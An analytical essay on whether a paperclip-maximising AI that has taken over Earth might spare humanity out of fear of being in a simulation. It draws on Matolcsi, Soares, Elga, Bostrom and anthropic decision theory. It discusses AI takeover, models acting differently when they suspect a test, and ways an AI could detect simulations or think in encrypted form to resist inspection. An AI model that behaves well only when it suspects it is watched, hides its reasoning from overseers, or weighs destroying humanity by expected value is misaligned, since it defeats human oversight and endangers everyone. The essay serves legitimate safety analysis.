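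No experiment yet shows how a reward-seeker would respond. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* recommends that about 5% of the effort on fitness-seeking go to studying and reducing such AIs' susceptibility to manipulation. It raises the open question of how they would treat the possibility that they were in a simulation designed to make them comply.

### Suspecting a test

Models already reason about whether someone is testing them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Developers now look for it, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026) lists it among the subjects of its alignment assessment. Redwood Research thinks AIs may become especially suspicious when the stakes look highest, perhaps because training has rewarded them for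 spotting tests.

A model's suspicion that its developers are testing it may affect how it behaves, which is some evidence that an AI could act differently because of who might be watching. But this suspicion requires no unusual beliefs about the model's place in the universe. Developers run tests constantly, and the model has read about them. Test scenarios also often contain clues, such as an implausible company or a temptation that seems too convenient. The model has no comparable evidence that a distant civilisation exists, let alone that this civilisation simulates AIs and rewards them for mercy.

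The two suspicions also concern different situations. In an ordinary test, the model runs on its developers' computers in what may well be base reality, and only the emails and files in front of it are fake. It can be sure that it is being tested without giving any weight to the idea that its whole world is a simulation. A maximiser that behaved well in such a test would do so because it hoped to be deployed and to have a real opportunity later, not because its developers were offering it ten planets.

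Fear of a developers' test might therefore restrain a maximiser early in a takeover, when it couldn't be sure that the opportunity was real. As it gained control of factories, power stations and the developers themselves, it would find a test less believable and have less reason to hold back. Distant simulators with enough resources, however, could fake all of those things. To take that possibility seriously at that stage, the maximiser would need an argument about how many such simulations exist, since looking for flaws in its surroundings might never show whether it was in one.

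## How an AI could come to believe it is in a simulation

To judge whether it is in a simulation, a maximiser that has taken over Earth must estimate how many AIs in its apparent situation are simulations, and then how likely it is to be one of them. Its conclusion is what philosophers call a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about who, where or when one is within a world.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

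*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) gives a well-known example of self-locating belief. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. A group of philosophers tells him in a message that they have built a perfect duplicate of him, memories included, and put it in a replica of the battlestation in their laboratory. The duplicate is now reading the same message. They will treat the duplicate well if he calls off the attack and surrenders, and torture him if he goes ahead.

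The real Dr. Evil is out of reach on the moon, but his duplicate has the same memories and also believes he is on the moon, so neither can tell which one he is. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should assign equal probability to both possibilities. Surrendering then makes sense if he dreads torture more than he wants to destroy the Earth. This reasoning applies even to a CDT agent, as it does in Matolcsi's simulations.

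Under Elga's principle of indifference, someone who is sure that his world contains several people in states he can't tell apart from his own should think himself equally likely to be each of them. Elga contrasts this with ordinary scepticism, where someone who wonders whether he is a brain in a vat can reply that such brains probably don't exist. Dr. Evil can't give that reply because he already accepts that his duplicate exists.

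The paperclip maximiser faces both kinds of doubt. It doesn't know whether any simulators exist, which is an ordinary question about the world that the principle doesn't help answer. It can use the principle only to divide the probability of each possible world among the AIs in that world that can't tell themselves apart.

Elga supports the principle with cases about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, scientists toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Both men wake up in the morning. In a variant, the scientists keep the duplicate in a coma if the coin lands heads, and Al if it lands tails, so only one man wakes up. Elga holds that the man who wakes up in the variant should still give heads a probability of 10%, so "heads, and I am Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". In the original case, the coin doesn't affect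 who is who, so "heads, and I am Al" is also one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". Therefore, if the coin landed tails, a man who wakes up is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al.

The argument's weak point is the variant. Suppose a man starts out 90% sure that he is Al. When he wakes up, two possibilities remain: he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the other man and it landed tails. Each had a probability of 9% (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), so he should now think heads 50% likely. The answer of 10% is right only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be either man, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

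Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to indifference principles in general. He distinguishes risk, where an agent has grounds for a definite probability, from uncertainty, where it has none. A fair coin toss is a risk. Dr. Evil faces uncertainty, because having no idea which man he is doesn't give him grounds to think the odds are even. Weatherson calls getting to the point where one can treat a question as a risk "a cognitive achievement", and he objects that indifference principles make it trivial. He adds that they tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases. With infinitely many duplicates, for instance, no equal share of probability adds up to one. He also finds difficulties in Elga's concept of evidence. One might hold, for example, that the real Dr. Evil's evidence includes the fact that he is looking at the moon, while the duplicate's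 does not.

Some people had doubted that future humans would keep a promise to run simulations. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether they would keep it either, so it would put the chance at 0.5 and take the deal. Weatherson criticises this kind of reasoning.

An AI that accepted Weatherson's distinction might instead work with a range of probabilities. Suppose its probability of being in a simulation that rewards mercy could be anything from 1% to 50%. If the reward for giving up one planet is ten planets, sparing Earth loses an average of 0.89 planets at 1% and gains an average of 4.5 at 50%. The AI then needs a further rule to decide. If it chose the act whose lowest average outcome across the range was better, it would destroy Earth.

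### Counting simulated observers

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom worked out what share of all people with experiences like ours are simulations. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number that each survivor runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, there are *fN* simulated people for every real person, and the simulated share is

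*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

A mature civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations of people with experiences like ours. If one civilisation in a hundred survives to maturity and each survivor runs a million simulations, 10,000 in every 10,001 people with such experiences are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost no survivors want to run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. He then uses a weaker principle than Elga's to get from the share of people who are simulated to what you should believe about yourself. If you know that a share *x* of people with your kind of experiences are simulated, and you know nothing else relevant, you should assign probability *x* to being simulated.

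Matolcsi wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mainly to raise an AI's estimate of *N*. He hopes that a young AI will read the post, see that some humans sincerely want to run simulations of takeovers, and infer that people in more successful civilisations would want to run them too. He thinks the argument also applies to us, and that we are probably in a simulation.

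In the comments, Matolcsi gives a small example in which evolved life succeeds at alignment in half of all branches of the universe, and each time it succeeds, it runs two simulations in which an unaligned AI takes over. A young AI comes online in a civilisation confined to one planet, knowing these figures and nothing else about its surroundings. Matolcsi says it should clearly think itself two thirds likely to be in a simulation, since there are two simulated takeovers for every real one.

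Yet Bostrom's formula with *f* = ½ and *N* = 2 gives one half. His formula is about people, and every civilisation contains real people, whether it succeeds or fails. Two branches therefore contribute two real civilisations and two simulated ones. But only the branch that failed contains a real unaligned AI. If *w* is the fraction of civilisations that succeed, the simulated share of unaligned AIs that take over is

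*wN* / (*wN* + 1 − *w*),

which is two thirds in the example.

An agent's reference class is the group it compares itself with. If the AI compares itself with the first powerful AI of every civilisation, its class has four members for every two branches: two AIs in simulations, one real unaligned AI and one real aligned AI. It should then assign a probability of one half to being in a simulation. If it also knows that its goals aren't the ones its makers intended, it can rule out being the aligned AI, which brings the probability back to two thirds.

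A young AI might not know this about itself. Successful civilisations might also have started with a real AI that looked equally unaligned, which they caught and corrected in time. That AI would belong in the class even if ours knew its own goals perfectly. The two formulas give almost the same answer when success is rare, but very different answers when it is common. If 90% of civilisations succeed and each successful one runs one simulation, the first formula gives 47% and the second 90%.

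Counting AIs is harder in an infinite universe, which may contain infinitely many of every sort. Matolcsi notes that people then compare situations by their relative "measure", a weight that need not follow simple counts. If simulated worlds had little measure, the simulators he describes could use physical planets instead, and he finds it hard to see why those would have less measure than Earth.

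### When only one of the worlds exists

In Matolcsi's example, the successful and unsuccessful branches all exist, and the AI has to work out which of their inhabitants it is. But a 50% chance of success could instead express ignorance about a single outcome. Matolcsi quotes Nate Soares, a co-author of the FDT paper, making this point in comments on an earlier post of Soares's own. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment need not think that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be largely settled. Humanity would then succeed in nearly all branches or fail in nearly all of them, and the AI wouldn't know which.

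The AI then needs a view about whether the number of observers in a possible world affects how likely that world is. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it should reason as if it were a random member of its reference class in the actual world, and the number of members doesn't make a world more or less likely. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it should weight each possible world in proportion to how many observers in the AI's situation that world contains.

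Suppose that humanity either wins and runs two simulations or loses and runs none, with equal probability. An agent using the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the winning world twice the weight, because that world contains two AIs in the agent's situation and the losing world contains one. It therefore thinks it is two thirds likely to be in a simulation. An agent using the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of only unaligned AIs that have taken over, keeps the probability of the winning world at one half, so it thinks it is one half likely to be in a simulation.

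If the SSA agent also includes the winners' own aligned AI in its reference class, its probability of being in a simulation falls from one half to two fifths. An AI in the winning world then has only a two-thirds chance of being unaligned, while an AI in the losing world is certain to be, so the agent's discovery that it is unaligned is evidence for the losing world.

Under SIA, the choice of reference class makes no difference here. But Bostrom objects to how SIA treats two theories of the cosmos that fit the evidence equally well when one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation. An SIA agent would be practically certain of the more populous theory without any astronomical observations to favor it. SSA avoids this result, but it depends on a reference class, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to choose one.

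### Combining a belief with a decision theory

A maximiser that knows how likely it is to be in a simulation still has to decide how to act, and that decision depends on how its anthropic assumption and its decision theory interact. Suppose that humanity wins with probability *w* and then runs *N* simulations, each of which gives *R* planets to an AI that spares its simulated Earth. If humanity loses, there is one real AI, which gives up *c* planets if it spares the real Earth. Only one of these two worlds exists, and the one where humanity wins contains no real AI of the maximiser's kind. All the AIs have the same information and reason in the same way.

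A UDT agent evaluates the policy of sparing Earth from its prior. The policy brings in *N* payments of *R* with probability *w* and costs *c* with probability 1 − *w*, so the agent spares Earth if

*wNR* > (1 − *w*)*c*.

An agent that updates begins by weighing whether it is simulated or real. Under SIA, it gives a weight of *wN* to being one of the simulated AIs and 1 − *w* to being the real one. Under SSA, with a reference class containing only AIs of this kind, the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*. The agent then works out what sparing Earth would be worth if it is in a simulation. A CDT agent counts only the payment *R* that its own act causes, since it treats the other AIs' choices as fixed. An EDT agent counts all *N* payments, because its sparing Earth is evidence that the others do too.

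The table shows weight multiplied by payment. The last three columns use *w* = 0.01, *N* = 100 and *c* = 1.

| How the AI reasons | Spares Earth if this exceeds (1 − *w*)*c* | *R* must exceed | If *R* = 2 | If *R* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | *wNR* | 0.99 | Spares | Destroys |
| SIA with CDT | *wNR* | 0.99 | Spares | Destroys |
| SSA with EDT | *wNR* | 0.99 | Spares | Destroys |
| SSA with CDT | *wR* | 99 | Destroys | Destroys |
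| SIA with EDT | *wN*²*R* | 0.0099 | Spares | Spares |

The SIA agent that follows CDT thinks it is about 50% likely to be in a simulation, and the SSA agent that follows EDT thinks it is 1% likely, but they act alike at every value of *R*. A larger number of simulations makes the first agent more confident that it will be rewarded, and makes the second expect a larger total reward if anyone is offering one. Both effects apply to an SIA agent that follows EDT, and neither applies to an SSA agent that follows CDT.

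Judged by the prior, these last two agents both make mistakes. If *R* is 2, a policy of sparing Earth gains two planets on average and loses 0.99, so the SSA agent that follows CDT misses out on about one planet. If *R* is 0.5, the policy gains half a planet on average and loses 0.99, so the SIA agent that follows EDT is about half a planet worse off.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs described the same pattern in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Whenever she wakes, she assigns heads a probability of one third if she uses SIA and one half if she uses SSA. People who give these answers are called thirders and halfers, respectively, which explains the last word in the title of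 *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can accept a bet that wins her $1 on tails and loses her $*x* on heads. Before going to sleep, she would want to accept it whenever *x* is below 2, because she would win twice on tails. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT would both accept whenever *x* is below 2. A halfer who follows CDT accepts only if *x* is below 1. A thirder who follows EDT accepts whenever *x* is below 4, and so loses money on average when *x* is between 2 and 4. Briggs concluded that thirders should follow CDT and halfers should follow EDT, since a bookmaker could offer either of the other two agents a set of bets that lost money however the coin landed. DiGiovanni, who doesn't think rational agents have to be consistent over time, could accept the arithmetic without thinking it shows a fault in the agent.

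Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2017) shows how to avoid choosing between SIA and SSA. His agents use the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, without estimating how likely they are to be any particular copy, and choose as if they controlled every decision linked to their own. For the maximiser, this gives the same condition as UDT.

Armstrong also shows that an agent's goals can make it behave as if it held a particular view about probability. Suppose an AI cared about the average reward per AI instead of the total number of paperclips. A hundred rewards of two planets each would then count as two planets, not two hundred, and the AI would spare Earth only if *wR* exceeded (1 − *w*)*c*. Its behaviour would look just like that of a maximiser that combined SSA with CDT.

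A CDT agent may take one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation. In *Can CDT Rationalise the Ex Ante Optimal Policy via Modified Anthropics?* (2024), Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked whether suitable self-locating beliefs could lead a CDT agent to follow the policy judged best in advance across Newcomb-like problems in general. They proved that, under certain conditions, a CDT agent with such beliefs could follow the best policies. But it could sometimes follow others too. For example, in Bell and colleagues' game for two copies, where both do better if both choose *a*, an agent that expects its copy to choose *b* has no causal reason to choose *a*.

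The five agents disagree partly because only one of the worlds is assumed to exist. Suppose instead that humanity wins in 1% of branches, that all the branches exist, and that the maximiser wants paperclips in all of them. SSA and SIA then give the same probability of being in a simulation, because the branches together count as one world and both depend on the proportions within it. An EDT agent reasons that if it spares Earth, so do all the others, real and simulated, and the total number of paperclips is the same whichever of them it is. Every agent in the table then spares Earth if *wNR* exceeds (1 − *w*)*c*. The choice between SSA and SIA therefore matters to the maximiser only insofar as it is unsure whether humanity could have succeeded anywhere.

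### Many simulations or large payments

In a UDT agent's sum, *N* and *R* appear only as a product, so only the total reward matters. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that simply maximises expected paperclips. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gave an example in which humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there. By simple counting, the AI is then a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in reality. Soares argued that an AI that cares about all of reality can still work out that it would gain more by taking the universe in front of it, because everything the survivors own amounts to only a billionth as much.

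That would be a decisive objection if the AI had to give up its universe. Soares withdrew it against the actual proposal when another commenter reminded him that the AI has to give up only one planet. If *w* is one in a billion and *c* is one planet, then *NR*, the total given in return, has to exceed about a billion planets, and the Milky Way probably contains more than that. Soares still maintained that neither the simulations nor their number added anything to the argument.

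The number of simulations matters for agents that don't reason like a UDT agent. Suppose the operators have 200 planets to give away, and the other figures are as in the table. If they run a hundred simulations that offer two planets each, they persuade every agent except the one that combines SSA with CDT. If they run a single simulation that offers all 200, all five agents spare Earth, because the five conditions are identical when *N* is 1. So for an AI that maximises expected paperclips, dividing the planets among many simulations brings no advantage when the total is large enough to make sparing Earth worthwhile given the AI's prior. When the total is too small for that, dividing it could persuade only the agent that combines SIA with EDT.

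Matolcsi nevertheless prefers many simulations, in case the first AI to take over is not an ideal reasoner. With a single simulation, an SIA agent in this example thinks it has only a 1% chance of being in it, and an AI that ignores small probabilities would dismiss the possibility. With a hundred simulations, the agent thinks its chance of being in one is about 50%. An AI that mainly wants to survive might also respond better to many simulations than to one large reward. The best way to use the planets therefore depends on what the AI is like, which the operators would have to find out.

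### Whether the AI could find out

These calculations all assume that a simulated AI and a real one can't tell their situations apart. Soares has argued that a superintelligence would recognize any simulation today's developers could build. He asks readers to imagine that slow, dim aliens have copied their minds and are running the copies through nested simulations, and to consider how they would know when they had got out. He lists some signs but warns that the list is incomplete.

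One sign is the amount of computing power available. The real world contains far more computing power than the AI itself uses, and physical experiments can confirm this. For instance, the AI could stir a tank of water and measure the eddies. Simulating turbulence accurately takes a great deal of computation, so a simulation that used little computation would show errors.

A continuous causal history is also evidence that the world is real. The real world is large enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI and its makers came to exist. It also reacts to the AI in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI makes superhumanly clever trades on a stock market, people respond with a billion trades of their own by the next day. A simulation's operators could easily produce a billion stupid trades, but would find it much harder to work out how a billion human-level traders would respond to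 moves cleverer than any they had seen.

The AI can also set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, recovering two prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, from their product takes an enormous amount of work, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The AI could factor such a product using the computers it appears to have. If the operators had much less computing power than they pretended, they couldn't supply the answer.

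Soares also thinks an AI could use the laws of physics to judge how far its world is simulated. He thinks the source code of a video game such as Minecraft is probably more complicated than the physics of our universe. An AI in Minecraft could infer that such a world exists mostly inside computers, while an AI in a world with very simple laws could infer that such a world exists mostly in its own right, even if someone somewhere is also simulating it. The second AI might then decide that its world is simulated only to a slight degree, and stop worrying about the possibility.

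In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi accepts that nobody could fool an AI with present technology, but he finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that a far more advanced civilisation wasn't simulating it. The AI wouldn't know what kinds of computation were possible outside its world, where the laws of physics might be different. The simulation's operators could also interfere with its sensors and its thinking.

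Most of the signs seem to be much weaker evidence if operators like these run the AI's world. Factoring a large number shows only that whoever runs the world has at least enough computing power to factor it. An AI that has just taken over one planet can't set a problem that needs more than one planet's computers, and the operators have many planets. If they let life evolve on a physical planet until it builds an AI, the planet's water is real and its history really happened. Simple laws of physics don't help the AI either, because such a planet obeys the same laws.

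The arguments about tampering are more evenly balanced. Operators could, for example, plant a false memory of having checked the factors. Soares replies that they would have to catch every check the AI made, and that an AI which suspected interference would take precautions. It could use the prime factors in many of its other thoughts and actions, so that many of these would fail if the factors were wrong. It might also learn to think in encrypted form, which would make its thoughts very hard to read or alter. To overcome these precautions, Soares says, the operators would need to understand the AI's mind well enough to have built an aligned AI in the first place. This is a strong objection to a plan by today's developers, who lack that understanding, but a much weaker one against Matolcsi's operators, who are assumed to have already solved alignment.

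Matolcsi suggests a more specific kind of tampering, in which the operators make a simulated AI reach a very low estimate of how likely humans were to solve alignment. A real AI that reached a very low estimate could then no longer trust it, because its own reasoning might have been tampered with. He has doubts about whether it would be ethical for the operators to tamper with the mind of something they had created, and thinks his other ideas would achieve most of the same effect without it. One is to build simulations whose universe looks much smaller than the operators' own, which would give an AI in any universe reason to suspect that there is a much larger one outside it.

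The operators' scruples matter because anything they refuse to simulate becomes evidence of base reality. Matolcsi points out that if they refused to create sentient AIs, a sentient AI would know it was not in a simulation. He is willing to create them if they end up glad to exist. But then an AI that was constantly miserable, and could never become glad to exist, might reasonably conclude that no humane civilisation was simulating it and that it was free to kill everyone. He sees no solution he would be willing to adopt. He also hopes to fill the simulations with people who only appear to be conscious, or with volunteer actors, so that nobody suffers. Someone certain of being conscious would then have some evidence of not being in a simulation, but the AI can't use this evidence because it can't tell whether other people are conscious. One commenter doubted that people can use it either,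 since an unconscious duplicate would say exactly the same things about itself.

The AI also has a reason to limit its investigation, since Matolcsi's rules forbid it to test whether it is in a simulation before it has made a binding commitment. The forbidden tests include building successors clever enough to see through the deception, colonising space on a large scale, and running computations that the AI expects to use a lot of the operators' resources. Soares's factoring test would probably break the rules. An AI that took the offer seriously would have to rely on evidence it came across in its ordinary work.

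A simulation doesn't have to be perfect to influence the AI. Suppose the maximiser initially thinks it is equally likely to be in a rewarding simulation or in base reality, and the simulation's operators offer ten planets for sparing one. It spares Earth as long as the odds of being in a simulation stay above one to ten. If it examines its surroundings and finds nothing wrong, the odds fall according to how many simulations would have shown a flaw. If four fifths of them would have, the odds drop to one to five, and it still spares Earth. The odds fall below one to ten only if more than nine tenths would have. The operators would still have to reward any AI that found a flaw and behaved well for the sake of the reward, but they would gain nothing by it, because no AI in base reality could mistake itself for one that had found a flaw.

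### Whether the details of its world would give it away

In his exchange with Matolcsi, Soares also argued that an AI could have reason to think it is real even if it found no flaw in its surroundings. The operators can't observe the worlds where humanity lost, so they have to guess which AIs arose there. There may be a vast number of plausible designs, very few of which actually arise. Suppose the designs differ in twenty binary details, which gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, equally plausible designs. Each simulation then has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing this particular AI. If the AI assumes that it is one of the few designs that actually arise, it should be nearly certain that it is real, unless the operators run millions of simulations. With a hundred binary details, no civilisation could run enough simulations to change that conclusion.

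Matolcsi answered that the AI, like the operators, can't tell which designs really arise and which only seem plausible. It may notice that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of them is called Sam Altman. But as far as it can tell, each of these facts is as improbable in a simulation as in reality, so none of them should change its estimate of two thirds.

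A commenter tried to revive the argument by imagining an ideal reasoner that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. To specify a real AI, one describes the laws of physics and then points to a place in the resulting universe. To specify a simulated AI, one does the same for the civilisation running the simulation, and then also points to the simulation. The second description is longer, so the reasoner should give it a lower probability. Matolcsi disagreed, saying that pointing to a computer and a time takes about as long as pointing to a planet and a time. Besides, if the simulation is a physical planet with its own evolved life, there is nothing extra to describe.

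The two agreed to a $100 bet, to be decided by judges, but Soares conceded while they were working out the terms. He accepted that the operators' guesses need not be more varied, in any way that mattered, than what nature produces. The operators could even avoid guessing by waiting for alien life to evolve in their own territory and reach the brink of building an unaligned AI. He thought AIs should accept the trade as long as they couldn't predict from their own values whether they were real or simulated. At least one commenter still disagreed, arguing that an ideal reasoner in base reality would notice that its world matched nothing the operators would have chosen to simulate. He admitted it was unclear how far this applied to a reasoner with limited powers.

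A young AI would have limited reasoning powers, and it may not go through any of this. Some commenters expected that simulation arguments that baffle humans wouldn't trouble an AI unless someone had designed it to be troubled by them. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail. He guesses that an AI that couldn't take such an argument seriously would also be unable to carry out a complicated takeover. But he notes that some people are very shrewd in politics and deception and would never give up anything because of a simulation argument, and an AI might be the same.

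## Who might be running the simulation, and what they would reward

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation can act on that suspicion only if it has some idea of what the simulators want. In Matolcsi's scenario, they want Earth to survive. Other simulators might want a demonstration of industrial skill, or might be studying something unrelated to Earth.

### Adding up the simulators

The comparison *p* × *R* > *q* × *C* allows for only one kind of simulator that cares about Earth. To allow for more, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that simulators of kind *i* are running the maximiser's world. Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be the difference that sparing Earth makes to the reward they give, in planets' worth of paperclips. It is positive if they reward sparing Earth, negative if they reward destroying it, and zero if they don't care. Sparing Earth then yields more expected paperclips if

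Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* × *D<sub>i</sub>* > *q* × *C*.

Suppose the maximiser considers two kinds of simulator. Friendly ones give ten planets to an AI that spares Earth, and ruthless ones give ten planets to an AI that pursues only efficiency, which includes using Earth as raw material.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Effect of sparing Earth, in planets | Probability × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reality | 0.965 | −1 | −0.965 |
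| Friendly simulators | 0.02 | +10 | +0.2 |
| Ruthless simulators | 0.015 | −10 | −0.15 |

The incentives from the two kinds of simulator nearly cancel out. Together they add 0.05 planets to the value of sparing Earth, far less than the 0.965 planets the AI expects to give up by sparing it. If both kinds offer the same reward of *R* planets, the gain is 0.005*R*, so *R* has to exceed 193. If the second kind didn't care about Earth, *R* would only have to exceed 48.25, so the rival simulators quadruple the reward needed even though they are less likely than the friendly ones.

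When the two probabilities are this close, small changes in them greatly affect the reward needed to save Earth. If the maximiser raised its estimate for ruthless simulators to 0.019 and lowered its estimate for base reality by the same amount, the reward needed would rise to 961 planets. At 0.02, no reward would be enough if the ruthless simulators matched it, but if they kept offering ten planets, anything above 58 from the friendly simulators would be enough. So to save Earth, the friendly simulators must either be more probable than the ruthless ones or offer a larger reward.

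This problem resembles a difficulty with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, since they would lose little if God did not exist and gain infinite happiness if he did. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible, and some of them might reward unbelief. If two gods with opposite demands both offer an infinite reward, then obeying either one has infinite expected value, even if one god is far less likely than the other, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer either.

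Finite rewards make the maximiser's problem easier. A simulator that is twice as likely counts twice as much, and two opposed simulators fully cancel out only if probability times reward is the same for both. Having no idea who the simulators are doesn't make them equally likely, as Weatherson argued about Dr. Evil and his duplicate.

But Pascal's difficulty returns if the maximiser can't cap the rewards. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes testing the rulers of simulated worlds by how they treat weaker creatures, and suggests that the reward for kindness might be a googolplex times more paperclips. If the maximiser gave one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> to a simulator that would give it 10<sup>40</sup> planets for destroying Earth, it would expect to lose ten billion planets by sparing Earth, and the more ordinary simulators would hardly affect its decision. Matolcsi's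 operators can't give more than their own universe contains, but an AI inside a simulation can't measure that universe.

### Demands that don't conflict

Many possible simulators want compatible things. In a comment on the karma tests, Matolcsi asked how an AI could know that it should be kind to humans and not to octopuses or rocks, since the simulators might be crystal people who hate to see rocks broken. The proposal's author answered that the AI should protect every weaker agent, since it will have something like 10<sup>22</sup> stars to work with. Leaving Earth alone would please both simulators who care about humans and those who care about octopuses, so their rewards would add up, and the maximiser would still give up only one planet. Only simulators who reward something incompatible with Earth's survival would reduce the total.

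Matolcsi agreed that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but pointed out that simulators might also want the AI to create beings who don't yet exist, or count almost anything as an agent. In that case, there would not be room for everyone.

Soares described another sort of competitor in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An AI in another branch of the universe might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the maximiser turned one planet into staples. This offer doesn't depend on simulations, and a staple maker has no reason to insist on Earth, so the maximiser could use Mars instead. But if there were more such offers than planets, the maximiser would give up two planets' worth of paperclips for each planet it left alone. *C* in the formula would double, and so would the number of paperclips someone would have to offer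 the maximiser to spare Earth.

### Whether descendants of humanity are the likeliest simulators

Soares has also objected that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward a paperclip maximiser for being nice to humans. They might just as well reward it for skill at its own goal, for example by giving the most planets to whichever AI made the most paperclips. The maximiser would then earn its reward by making paperclips, as it would have done anyway.

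Matolcsi replies that a young AI would ask who might want to simulate Earth on the brink of advanced AI. He thinks the most salient answer is the descendants of a civilisation much like ours, either humans with an aligned AI or unaligned AIs that took over. He argues that the humans have at least as good a reason to run such simulations as the unaligned AIs do, so the chance that the simulators are friendly is at least as high as the chance that humanity ended up with an aligned AI. For example, if that chance was 20%, an AI that assumes it is in a simulation should think it at least 20% likely that the simulators are friendly.

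The remaining four fifths would count against Earth only if the unaligned AI running the simulation rewarded destruction. It might instead simulate its own past to study how it arose, or to predict what other civilisations are like, without rewarding anything the simulated AI did.

Matolcsi says the plan could fail if there are too many possible simulators. The AI might find so many reasons for someone to simulate our world that a successful humanity no longer stood out among them. It could then ignore simulators altogether, or obey whichever kind it thought most likely. He considers it quite unlikely that many other hypotheses would come close to the human one. He also thinks the AI would be good at working out what human simulators want, because in training it had to predict which actions people would approve of, although the simulators themselves would have given it no feedback.

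One kind of evidence the maximiser could look for is a motive for running the simulation. People who survive might reward an AI for sparing Earth because they once feared losing their families. It is harder to see what anyone would gain by giving planets to an AI for destroying a world that nobody else would ever visit. A manufacturer choosing an AI for its factories might want to measure efficiency, but it could do that without giving the AI ten planets.

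The contents of the world are also evidence about who, if anyone, is simulating it. Someone testing how well an AI makes paperclips needs ore, machines and the AI, but doesn't obviously need billions of people with a detailed history. If the maximiser finds such people around it, it should consider friendly simulators more likely relative to ruthless ones, but not relative to base reality, which would also contain the people.

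Written promises like Matolcsi's might also change the odds. In the example above, if reading such promises led the AI to double the weight it gives friendly simulators relative to the other two hypotheses, the number of planets needed in exchange for Earth would fall from 193 to about 39.

The strength of this evidence depends on why people make the promises. A commenter on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* argued that a few humans doing odd things is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in the universe, especially if they do them to influence a superintelligence. The commenter added that a powerful civilisation that had already solved alignment would have no reason to start running these tests. The proposal's author replied that any civilisation containing a group that feared total defeat might have a similar motive. If so, more civilisations might offer rewards,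 but it doesn't follow that they would still give them once the danger had passed.

In the same discussion, Matolcsi suggested that an AI could keep its list of candidates short by starting with a Schelling point, an option that separate parties are likely to settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. His example is the set of winners, both human and AI, in all the branches of the universe that have separated since the day ChatGPT came out. These winners could reach a bargain first and then deal with more distant groups. The AI would know much more about the other winners' values than about those of crystal people. But it would still have to believe that the others would choose the same starting point, and Matolcsi expects agreement on one to become harder as the groups become more distant.

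### Counter-simulations

An unaligned AI that wiped out humanity could also run simulations, as Lucius Bushnaq objected in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. It could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, in just enough detail to fool a young AI. A young AI that expected this would have to consider that it might be in a simulation run by an older version of itself, which would approve of it making paperclips.

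To work out how many counter-simulations the AI needs, let *w* be humanity's chance of winning, as before. Suppose that humans run *s* simulations if they win and the AI runs *t* if it wins. A world where humans win contains *s* AIs in the young AI's situation, and a world where they lose contains 1 + *t*, the real one and its simulated copies. An AI that weights each world by this number assigns the following probability to being in a human simulation:

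*ws* / (*ws* + (1 − *w*)(1 + *t*)).

To bring this down to some target *p*, the AI has to run

*t* = *ws*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *w*)) − 1

counter-simulations. When *w* and *p* are small and the number of simulations is large, this is roughly *sw*/*p*, which is Bushnaq's figure.

Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of winning and would run 10,000 simulations if it did. Without counter-simulations, the young AI is about 99% sure that it is in a human simulation. To lower that probability to one in eleven, the AI needs about 1,010 counter-simulations, only a tenth as many as the humans run, because it wins 99 times as often. It would also have a whole universe's resources to run them, and Bushnaq thought they could be short and crude.

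The one-in-eleven threshold for sparing Earth applied when the AI could only be in a simulation that would reward it or in base reality. Counter-simulations add a third possibility, but if they don't reward anything, they don't affect the AI's decision. The young AI is still about a hundred times as likely to be in a human simulation as in base reality, so giving up one planet for a chance at ten is still an excellent bet. Using counter-simulations to make a human simulation less probable would work only on an AI that ignored unlikely possibilities or acted on the most likely one alone.

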